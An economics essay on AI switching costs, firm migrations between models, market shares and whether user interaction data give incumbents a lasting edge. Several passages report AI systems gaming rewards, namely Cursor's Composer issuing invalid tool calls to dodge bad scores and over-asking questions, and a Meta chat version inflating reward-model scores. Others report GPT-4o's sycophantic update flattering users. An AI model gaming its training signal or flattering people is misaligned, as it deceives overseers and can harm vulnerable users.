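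A user who switches AI agents can sign in again within minutes but may need months to trust the new agent with money. Suppose the user has it pay three bills a week and checks each payment until fairly sure that it gets fewer than one in twenty wrong. An agent that got exactly one in twenty wrong would have a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%, of making 59 correct payments in a row. A careful user would therefore want to see about 59 correct payments in a row, which would take at least 20 weeks. No import tool can shorten that wait, but independent tests of the agent or a promise from its maker to refund mistakes could. Many people will be less careful and grant full access on the first day, so they will face almost no delay.

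Agents may also make multi-homing harder. A person can ask two assistants the same question and ignore the worse answer, but two agents with access to the same accounts might both pay a bill or move the same appointment. Users will probably give each task to only one agent, so a challenger will have fewer chances to be compared with the incumbent. OpenAI brought Dots to its Plus subscribers only on December 2, 2026, and most of them have few routines to lose so far.

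## Estimating what switching costs firms and developers

A firm that builds a product on an AI model has software, tests and contracts that depend on that particular model. Switching means changing them, which is work a consumer never has to do, although the firm has no personal history to move to the new model.

### What a firm has to redo

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe one such change at their employer, the software company Verint. Its question-answering system for call-centre staff handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire.

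Verint first checked possible replacements for bias, privacy risks, licensing, cost and regional availability, which left 11 models. It dropped two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce answers in the format its software reads, then compared the rest on correctness, style and speed. The old prompt worked surprisingly well with the new models, and rewriting it in three different ways brought no clear improvement.

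Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most of the work and an Amazon model for processing files. On Verint's own test questions, Qwen gave correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than the old model, and was cheaper and faster. Anthropic's newer Claude 4.5 Haiku scored highest on correctness but cost more and was unavailable in several regions. Verint would probably have gained by switching earlier, but it only looked for alternatives because the old model was being retired.

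| What the firm has to redo | What that involves | Does a routing service help? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model | Request format, model name, settings | Yes, it removes most of the work |
| Prompts | Instructions tuned to the old model | No |
| Tests | Sample questions, and people to grade some of the answers | A little, by making more models easy to try |
| Tool connections | How the model searches documents or calls other software | Partly |
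| Security and legal review | Privacy, licensing, where the data go | No, and the service itself needs a review |
| Contracts | Committed spending, prepaid credits | Only for usage bought through the service |
| Staff habits | Skill with one company's coding agent or office assistant | No |

### Common interfaces and routing services

Each AI company's API expects requests in its own format. A common interface accepts one format and translates it for every company, so a programmer can change models by changing the model's name. A routing service also handles the accounts and bills, chooses among the firms that host a model, and sends a request to a backup model if the first one fails. The leading service is OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models and charges 5.5% on the credits its customers buy, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*.

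Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that only 6.4% of the businesses that buy AI use routing platforms, based on payments that American businesses make through Ramp's corporate spending platform.

Routing also adds a cost. When a customer keeps sending the same long text, the model's provider can store it in processed form and charge much less for reusing it. A new provider has nothing stored. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the first request to a new provider cost about 13 times as much as a repeat request to the old one for a history of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), and about 26 times as much for 200,000. A firm that moves once pays this extra cost only once, because the new provider then has its own stored copy. When neither provider had anything stored, the new one was more than 40% cheaper.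 The extra cost matters more to a firm whose software switches between providers in the middle of a long task.

### What developers do when a model retires

When a company retires a model, requests to it fail, so developers who still use it have to decide what to do. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects moving away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. Among 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% went to a different company. Another 16% added a second company's model while keeping the first company's. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely than others to switch companies.

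The amount of work depended on how the software used the model. The median change added 6 lines of code if the software only sent prompts, 63 if the model used tools, and 155 if it searched a collection of documents. It added 693 lines if the developers had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own examples), because that training does not carry over. Most of these switches were between models from the same company, so switching to a rival's model would probably take more work.

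Kim concludes that a common interface reduces the work of switching. The medians don't show this, since projects that already had a common interface added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects without one. This may be because larger projects are more likely to have an interface. Only 3% of the changes occurred in projects that had one.

The share of Google users who moved to Bing when they had to choose was also small, like the 8% figure here. But a model's retirement only forces developers to edit their code, and the easiest edit is to enter the name of the same company's next model. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, which suggests that many developers were not paying much attention. The study covers public code, so large firms with purchasing departments may behave differently.

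### Changing leaders on OpenRouter

Demirer and colleagues combined OpenRouter's published usage figures with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google had just over 40% by midyear, and xAI surged in late August with a cheap coding model that some apps offered free. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

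During this turnover, existing customers usually stayed with the same company when they upgraded, while new demand went to other companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. xAI's coding model took a large share without visibly slowing its main rivals. Demirer and colleagues caution that other events around a launch could distort these comparisons.

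On Azure, the share of firms using a single model fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% in mid-2025. Most firms that used several still sent more than 90% of their usage to one, a pattern the researchers interpret as experimentation. However, Azure's customers mostly chose among OpenAI's models in that period. A firm that used two OpenAI models on Azure counts as multi-homing, while one that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud does not. The finding is therefore good evidence that firms settle on one model for most of their work, but weak evidence about their loyalty to a company.

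### Why cheap open-weight models did not take over

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that these models' share of OpenRouter tokens stayed below 30%, but their weekly figures show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December.

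*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes the popularity of expensive closed models as a sign that customers pay for reliability, integration and avoiding migration. Reliability may well matter, but avoiding migration is a weak explanation for behaviour on OpenRouter, where changing models can take one line of code. Customers there may still stay with a model to avoid testing a new one, or because they value abilities that benchmarks miss. A share that rises by 20 points and falls back within a year also suggests that many customers switch easily.

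Several firms often host the same open-weight model, so a customer can change hosts without changing a prompt, and model quality is a weaker explanation for staying with one host. When one host was 10% cheaper, it handled only about 11% more tokens. If customers cared only about price, nearly all would have gone to the cheapest host. Differences in speed, reliability and data policies may keep customers from switching, and so may inattention.

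### What the OpenRouter retention study shows

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter's internal records to group users by the month they first tried a model. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were active on it in the fifth month. Later groups left faster. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, call this pattern the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, when a new model is the first to solve a difficult problem, developers who had that problem build their systems around it and see little reason to leave.

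The same numbers could appear without anybody becoming attached. Suppose that 90% of developers with a finished product are still using a model in the fifth month, compared with 10% of people who are only experimenting. If 37.5% of the first group have finished products, its retention is

0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 40%

If only 12.5% of a later group do, its retention is 20%. The early group looks twice as loyal because it contains different people. Developers with a demanding problem are likely to try a promising model in its first weeks, so the groups probably do differ in this way.

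New versions also complicate the results, because the study measures loyalty to a model, not to the company behind it. A developer who upgrades from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counts as lost, although Anthropic keeps the customer. People who start using a model late have less time before its successor comes out, so they will seem less loyal even if they behave exactly like the early users. Retirement can't explain the 40%, because the data end in November 2025 and Anthropic shut down Claude 4 Sonnet in June 2026. But it does mean no group could stay with that model for much more than a year.

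Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later came back. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work, which would mean switching was easy in both directions. Researchers could test lock-in better by following each account across all of a company's models. They could then compare early and late users with similar workloads to see whether the early users were slower to leave when a rival cut its prices.

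### How business customers moved from 2023 to 2026

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of what large organisations spend on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%, and Google's from 7% to 21%. Yet only 11% of teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a company they already used.

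As in the consumer market, growth can explain how the leader lost so much share while few customers left. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* puts spending at $3.5 billion in November 2024 and $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Even if customers had kept spending the original $3.5 billion with the same companies, it would have made up only 42% of the later total.

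The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Surveys also disagree about which company was ahead. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first in mid-2025, with 32% of usage to OpenAI's 25%. a16z found that OpenAI still had about 56% of spending, though it was losing share to Anthropic and Google. Menlo's latest report (2026) puts enterprise spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's figure.

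Payment records, which don't depend on managers' memories, show a similar reversal. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's share of American businesses on Ramp quadrupled in a year to 34.4% in April 2026, while OpenAI's hardly grew. Since OpenAI had 32.3% that month, it must have had almost four times as many business customers on Ramp as Anthropic a year earlier, a lead that vanished within the year. By August, Anthropic had 43.8% and OpenAI 39.8%.

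Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI company. That is much higher than the 11% of teams that had changed providers, but the two figures cover different groups and years. Some of the customers who switched to Anthropic may also have kept paying their old company. In May, 52% of the businesses that used either OpenAI or Anthropic used both.

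Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, offers two explanations for the overlap. It should last if engineers and sales staff prefer different products, but shrink if firms are trying a second supplier before choosing one.

An earlier survey found even more multi-homing. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, asked business leaders which AI tools their organisations used, and 80.4% named tools built on more than one model. Almost two in five named four or more. The share using more than one model ranged from 69% in manufacturing to 91% in technology. The researchers see multi-homing as a deliberate hedge against lock-in.

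Only 0.5% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and those who did were probably unusually interested in AI. One of the researchers later joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. The larger problem is that a firm counts as multi-homing, or using more than one supplier, if its marketing team uses ChatGPT and its accountants use Microsoft Copilot, even if neither team could easily switch.

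### Which customers gain most from moving

Much of the cost of changing models is the same whether a firm sends a thousand requests a month or a hundred million, but the savings grow with use. If a migration costs C dollars and a rival is cheaper by a fraction s of a monthly bill B, the firm recovers its costs after

C / (s × B) months

Suppose a migration costs $50,000 and cuts a firm's monthly AI spending by 40%. A firm that spends $2,000 a month would need more than five years to recover the cost, which is too long when prices and models change every few months. A firm that spends $500,000 a month would recover it in about a week. Even if more complicated systems raised the larger firm's migration cost to $1 million, it would recover the cost in five months.

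Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders on Ramp account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue. A modest switching cost may lock in the typical small customer, while most of the revenue comes from firms that could profitably switch.

So far, firms trying to save money seem to have done so mainly by moving to cheaper models from the same AI companies. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Ramp attributes the growth in usage to cheaper models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of OpenAI or Anthropic customers to cheaper Chinese models. A company that sells both expensive and cheap models can keep customers who want to spend less, but it earns less from them.

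### Selling whole workflows

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that switching costs are minimal for models but will rise as AI companies sell more of the software and services around them. They reason that if several companies sell nearly identical models at similar cost, each can win customers by charging slightly less, until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. At a 5% profit margin, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to sell products that are harder to replace.

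AI companies could store a customer's documents, instructions and business processes, or sign contracts that make leaving expensive. Google and Microsoft can add AI to office software that a firm already pays for. Staff may also become skilled with one company's agent and less able to work without it. The most extreme case is an agent that works with every team and picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur warn that unless the firm can take that knowledge elsewhere, it will have "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired."

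They say Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, is perhaps the first such product from a major AI company, so this kind of lock-in has had little time to develop. They also acknowledge that experienced buyers will demand portability before signing, and that attempts to build marketplaces around AI products, such as OpenAI's GPT store, have mostly failed. If they are right about lock-in, firms that adopt these agents should become less likely to use two suppliers for the same work. Ramp's overlap figures can't show this yet, because they record which suppliers a firm pays but not which tasks it pays for.

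### Letting agents do the migration

AI may also make switching platforms cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating measurable work is falling rapidly, while the cost of checking it remains tied to scarce human time. A migration involves both kinds of work. An agent can rewrite prompts, change API calls and run the tests, but somebody has to decide whether the new system is good enough for customers.

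Rewriting code to switch platforms is already cheap. *What a diff makes* (2025) reports fees of $0.41 to $3.79 for using GPT-4o to migrate one application's code. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author, but only 4.5% mentioned a test suite. Many developers apparently keep switching costs low by doing little checking, which is workable for a hobbyist but probably not for a bank.

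Checking is harder to automate, as Verint found. Three people graded 146 answers to test how reliable automatic graders were. On Verint's own questions, the best of these graders accepted about 38% of the wrong answers, although the sample was small and the true rate could be between 19% and 58%. Using one AI model to approve another would therefore have let many mistakes through. But people need to grade each set of questions only once. Verint can then correct for the automatic grader's errors when it compares later models, so its next migration should cost less.

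Cheap agents therefore weaken the lock-in that comes from code more than the kind that Narayanan and Kapur fear. An agent can read a firm's software and rewrite it for another model, but it can't copy what a rival's agent has learned unless the rival provides an export. It could learn some of the same things from the firm's emails and documents, as the first agent did. A firm that keeps its instructions, test questions and records of past decisions on its own systems will have much less to rebuild when it switches.

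## Estimating how much user interactions improve the product

To improve an AI assistant with interaction data, a company must choose which conversations to learn from, work out which answers were good, train a new version and check that it serves people better. If this works much better with a billion users than with a hundred million, an early leader can offer new users a better product. Several companies have reported gains from training on interaction data, but there is little evidence on how much those gains depend on the number of users.

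### From a conversation to a new version

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula and gets one that shows an error for empty cells. The user points this out, receives a corrected formula and copies it. The company first has to check that it may train on this conversation, since many assistants let people opt out. Software then filters out personal details and unsafe material.

Most of the remaining conversations go unused because there are too many of them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects conversations to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software groups similar messages and discards near-duplicates. Meta then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% comes from the start of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%. Without that 3% limit, a few popular characters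 could dominate the training.

Next, the company has to turn reactions into something a model can learn from. It could pair the failed formula with the corrected one and label the second as better. It could also train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers by predicting how highly people would rate them. In supervised fine-tuning, the assistant's model then learns to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

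The company tests the new version on questions it kept out of the training data to see whether the model has lost skills or become less safe. If the results are good, it runs an A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one. Meta usually gives each version 10% of its traffic and compares them over a week. The company then releases the better version to everyone, and their conversations with it provide data for the next round.

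### Four uses of the same data

The spreadsheet conversation could help the company in four ways, and each benefits from more users for a different reason.

| Use of the data | What the company could learn | Why more users would help |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what people ask | People need formulas that cope with empty cells | Rare requests turn up more often |
| Learning which answers people prefer | The second formula was better than the first | More answers receive a rating or a correction |
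| Reading implicit signals | The user copied the second formula and asked nothing more | Chance differences between users average out |
| Running experiments | A new version produces fewer failed formulas | Smaller improvements become detectable |

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed approval, while 26.5% repeated a request with some feedback, such as a correction or clarification.

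Implicit signals are also harder to collect in a conversation than in a search engine, where a click shows which result the user chose. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) points out that many AI assistants get almost no such clicks, and tests mouse movements and eye tracking as replacements. Programming tools have much better signals because they can record what people do with the code.

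### Learning from what programmers keep

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, then updates and tests the model. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

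In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Delays also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

Gains this small are hard to detect without a lot of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a test needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

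Here p is the share of people who complain and d is the change in that share. If 10% of users normally complained, a 3.13% fall would bring that share to 9.69%, and a test would need about 147,000 people in each group to detect it. A company with 20,000 users could easily miss the improvement and discard a useful change. Having more users therefore helps a company run experiments even if it never trains a model on their conversations.

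An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests code as the programmer types. Cursor reported that after live training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the improvement was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer gamed its reward. The model reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would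 otherwise have edited less and less.

The researchers argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, which records only a higher score. But Cursor noticed the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and that required engineers who knew what to track.

Cursor's models also depend on more than user data. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the next Composer started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and then went through large-scale training in an imitation of the Cursor editor.

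The Chinese technology company Tencent learns from programmers' finished work instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its CodeBuddy assistant records where it offered a suggestion, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats the code then in that place as the right answer. A second AI model shortens this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples.

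Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code that the model wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The share of code is probably the better measure, since a model can raise its acceptance rate without helping much. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that focusing on acceptance for its Copilot assistant could favour many short, simple suggestions.

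CodeBuddy's acceptance rate among people outside Tencent also rose, from 25% to 37.6%. The increase is some of the most direct evidence of learning across users, because code written by one group improved suggestions for another.

More than 10,000 programmers used Tencent's CodeBuddy each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day in total. The main training set had only 50,000 examples, less than 2% of that number. Collecting them would have taken a larger share of a day's requests, because many requests yield no usable example, but the study does not show that Tencent needed so many users. Dong and colleagues also kept improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data during the five months, so better methods may explain much of the gain. They nevertheless conclude that the process gives a widely used product a self-reinforcing advantage.

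### Meta's fifteen generations of chat characters

Meta built 15 generations of its character model between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from its own Llama 3.1. After the public launch in July 2024, it ran week-long live tests of eight of them, and seven improved on the version they replaced. Nie and colleagues measured engagement by breadth, roughly the share of days on which the average person used the product, and depth, the amount of use among those who used it at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

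The depth figure counts only people who used the product that week. A version that attracts many occasional users could therefore lower average depth even if no existing user uses the product less, and a version that drives occasional users away could raise it.

Meta calls this process a flywheel. Users supplied many of the conversations, but Meta paid trained annotators to compare pairs of answers and choose the more engaging one, and it used their choices to train its main reward model.

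Meta also trained models to predict five user reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It found that these signals were noisy and could be gamed. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a character's final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. They also gave it at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common, so the prediction also rewarded flattery. Meta used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions in the end, as a secondary aid in selecting training examples.

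Version 12, the one failure among the eight, shows that a reward model can be misleading. In 70.7% of comparisons, the reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing real people. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

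Optimising for social chat also made the model worse at mathematics. By version 7, the last before the launch, it scored 50.5% on a set of difficult problems, compared with 68% for a standard Llama model of the same size. The lower score may not matter for a fictional character, but it would for a general-purpose assistant.

### What feedback adds in ordinary conversations

Jin and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measure the value of users' feedback separately from the value of their questions. They took conversations in which a user had corrected or clarified something, had a small Llama model rewrite its answer using that feedback, and trained it to prefer the new answer. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52% afterwards.

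The researchers also trained a copy on answers rewritten without the feedback. It won 46.3% of the time, so only 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain came from the feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, the feedback added only half a point to the main score, which corrects for answer length.

Careful selection mattered more, since the gain in the comparison with ChatGPT fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 when the researchers skipped their quality filter. They also reported a rise in accuracy on science and mathematics questions from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users who pointed out mistakes in that experiment were simulated.

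Jin and colleagues also trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from only 10. The model trained on conversations from more people did better. This supports the idea that a large user base has some value beyond the volume of data it produces, but 1,268 people is tiny compared with the number who use ChatGPT or Gemini.

Other researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the tests are partly at fault. In their experiments, answers revised with feedback fixed the user's problem much more often than answers revised without it, but AI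 judges frequently preferred answers that had not fixed it. If that is common, the 5.7 points that Jin and colleagues measured with an AI judge may be too low.

### When approval makes a model worse

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

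OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI released the new version after offline results generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when A/B tests looked good.

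More users would not have corrected the error. Suppose 50% of people give a thumbs-up to a sound answer and 55% to a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, the flattering answer gets more thumbs-up about three times in four. With 10,000 ratings of each, it does so almost every time. More data reduce the effect of chance, but if people tend to rate the worse answer higher, they also make the company more certain of the wrong conclusion.

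A deliberate experiment with heart-shaped "love" reactions had a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared three versions of a model in live use, with at least a million prompts each. Versions trained with more weight on predicted love reactions received more of them. But the most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. It may have learned that people often give positive feedback when they say goodbye, a pattern Meta noticed with thumbs-up ratings.

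Customers' politeness can also make interaction data misleading. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that worked on 30 simulated tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted, in 127 runs of up to a year each. In an online shop, models that learned from the true outcome of each purchase raised their score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. Other models learned from a program that judged success from customers' reactions. One version of this program counted remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as signs of success, and three of the five models trained with it fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night.

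A stricter reader, which ignored unclear reactions, kept four of five models close to the best score for two weeks. But it found only about two usable lessons a day, and by day 60 those four had fallen to scores between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why.

The reader failed for a different reason in a customer-service simulation, where customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking and sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. As a result, 80% of the conversations the model learned from were failures. The larger of the two models Kongsilp tested went from completing 23% of test tasks to completing 4%. Models that learned from true outcomes also fell, to 13%, so learning from misjudged conversations explains only part of the drop.

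Kongsilp simulated all of the users and used models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. Even so, a company can't learn from a user's reaction what the user didn't know. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks about a contract or a drug interaction usually has no quick way to check the answer. A company with a billion users should therefore learn more from them about code than about legal advice.

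Engagement can also rise while quality falls. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025), an account of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was too eager to validate users. OpenAI overruled the team after A/B tests showed that people were more likely to return. According to The Decoder, the same investigation identified nearly 50 people who suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

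An assistant trained to bring people back could strengthen its maker's lead without giving better answers. People spend more time in ChatGPT than in its rivals, but for the same reason, this is poor evidence that it is the better product.

### Why better versions do not show the value of more users

Meta's versions differed in much more than their training data. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10 also offered pictures without being asked, and this and other changes added a further 2.1%. In a separate test, a different reinforcement learning method raised breadth by 1.5% with the same data. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in engagement did not come entirely from model updates.

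OpenAI also combines many small adjustments in each update. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes the same practice at a commercial search service, where live tests cover so many changes at once that nobody can tell what each one contributed. A rival with no users could copy some of these changes, such as a new training method.

Another weakness of live tests is that people ask for different things when the model improves. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that each write a usable routine email 90% of the time. The better model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. In the next round, it receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. Over both rounds, the better model succeeds 81.1% of the time and the weaker one 86.7%, although the better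 model is at least as good at both kinds of request. An improved version may also show no gain for a while if users have learned not to ask for what it can now do.

Meta did run one comparison that changed only the data, training one copy of a model on prompts from recent conversations and another on prompts from users of earlier versions. The recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The company's reward models also quickly became less accurate on newer data. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's pairs but only 57.2% of October's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

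If other assistants work the same way, ChatGPT's advantage depends more on how many people use it now than on the conversations it has collected since 2022. A leader that lost its users would soon lose much of the benefit of their data, and a fast-growing rival would not need to collect as many conversations as the leader has stored.

### A test that would isolate it

Even a perfect measurement of what user data contribute would not answer the question about early leads, because the leader's rivals have users too. If Q(n) is the quality of a model that learns from n users, the leader's advantage from its data is

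Q(leader's users) − Q(rival's users)

Suppose a model scores 60 with no user data, 69 with data from 100 million people and 70 with data from a billion. A leader with a billion users then gains ten points from their data, but is only one point ahead of a rival with 100 million users.

OpenAI or Google could estimate these values by training copies of one model on data from different numbers of users, such as none, 1%, 10% and all of them. The copies would need the same computing power, training method and amount of paid annotation. The company should randomly select people rather than individual conversations, since the comparison between 1,268 people and 10 suggests that variety matters. It could then run blind comparisons of the copies' answers to the same questions and release each copy to a random group of users. Li's example shows why both tests are useful. The blind comparisons measure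 quality on equal terms, while the release also accounts for how people change what they ask.

Researchers have run smaller tests of this kind. Dong and colleagues found that CodeBuddy's score on an offline Python test generally rose as they increased the training data from 30,000 examples to 200,000. *Vela* (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the number of examples of user behaviour. The score on its own benchmark rose from 51.5 to 59.2 with the first 4,700 examples and reached 63 with 75,000. Both tests varied the number of examples, not the number of users, and neither measured whether people preferred the result.

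A single round of training would also miss any feedback that builds up over time. To measure it, each copy would have to keep learning from its own group of users for several months, with one group ten times the size of another. If across-user learning strengthens a lead, the gap in quality between the copies should widen with each round. If the gap stays the same or shrinks, the larger group makes its copy better but doesn't give it a growing advantage.

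The value of experiments needs a separate estimate. A company could recalculate the result of each past A/B test from a random tenth of the participants and count how often it would have made a different decision about the release. OpenAI, Google and Meta could do this with records they already have.

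## Judging whether rivals can match the data advantage

A company with ten times as many conversations as its rival may have a much better assistant, a slightly better one, or one that is no better, depending on how soon extra data stop helping, how quickly old data go out of date, and whether the rival can learn the same things from another source. A rival can also make up for a weaker product by charging less, which the best-known model of such competition includes.

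### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model firms that improve their products by learning from customers. In their 2020 working paper, an incumbent and an entrant with the same costs compete on price over many periods. A customer values firm i's product at

s(i) + f(i, N)

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, and N is the number of periods the firm has already served the market. The learning curve f gives the value that data add, which rises with N until the firm has nothing more to learn. All customers have the same tastes, so the firm with the better offer in each period serves everyone and collects all the data.

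A firm that is still learning has a reason to sell below cost, because each sale also brings data that will make its product worth more later. The outcome therefore depends on future products as well as today's. Slightly rearranged, Hagiu and Wright's result is that the incumbent keeps its customers for good if

s(I) + F(I) > s(E) + F(E)

where I is the incumbent, E is the entrant and, for each firm,

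F = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N + 1) + δ² f(N + 2) + …]

δ is the value today of a dollar received one period from now. F is a weighted average of what data will add to the firm's product over time if it wins every period from now on.

Suppose that for either firm, each period of data adds $2 to the product's value, up to a maximum of $10 after five periods, and that δ is 0.9. The incumbent has already reached the maximum, so its F is $10. The entrant has no data, but its F is $7.37 because it would learn quickly if it won. The entrant therefore wins if its product, leaving aside the value of data, is at least $2.63 better, even though its data disadvantage today is $10.

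But winning would be expensive. If the entrant's product is $3 better apart from the data advantage, customers at first value it at $7 less than the incumbent's. The incumbent can cut its price to cost, so the entrant has to sell at $7 below cost, then at $5, $3 and $1 below in successive periods. It loses $16 per customer before it earns anything, and eventually makes $3 per period. Google could pay for these losses from its other businesses, while a start-up would have to persuade investors to wait. If they were so impatient that δ was 0.5, the entrant's product would have to be $8.06 better to break even, instead of $2.63.

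The incumbent is safer if it has more data, if it still has a lot to learn, or if the entrant learns slowly. But an entrant with less data can win if it learns more from each conversation. If the two products are equally good and more data would improve neither, the incumbent's extra data give it no advantage.

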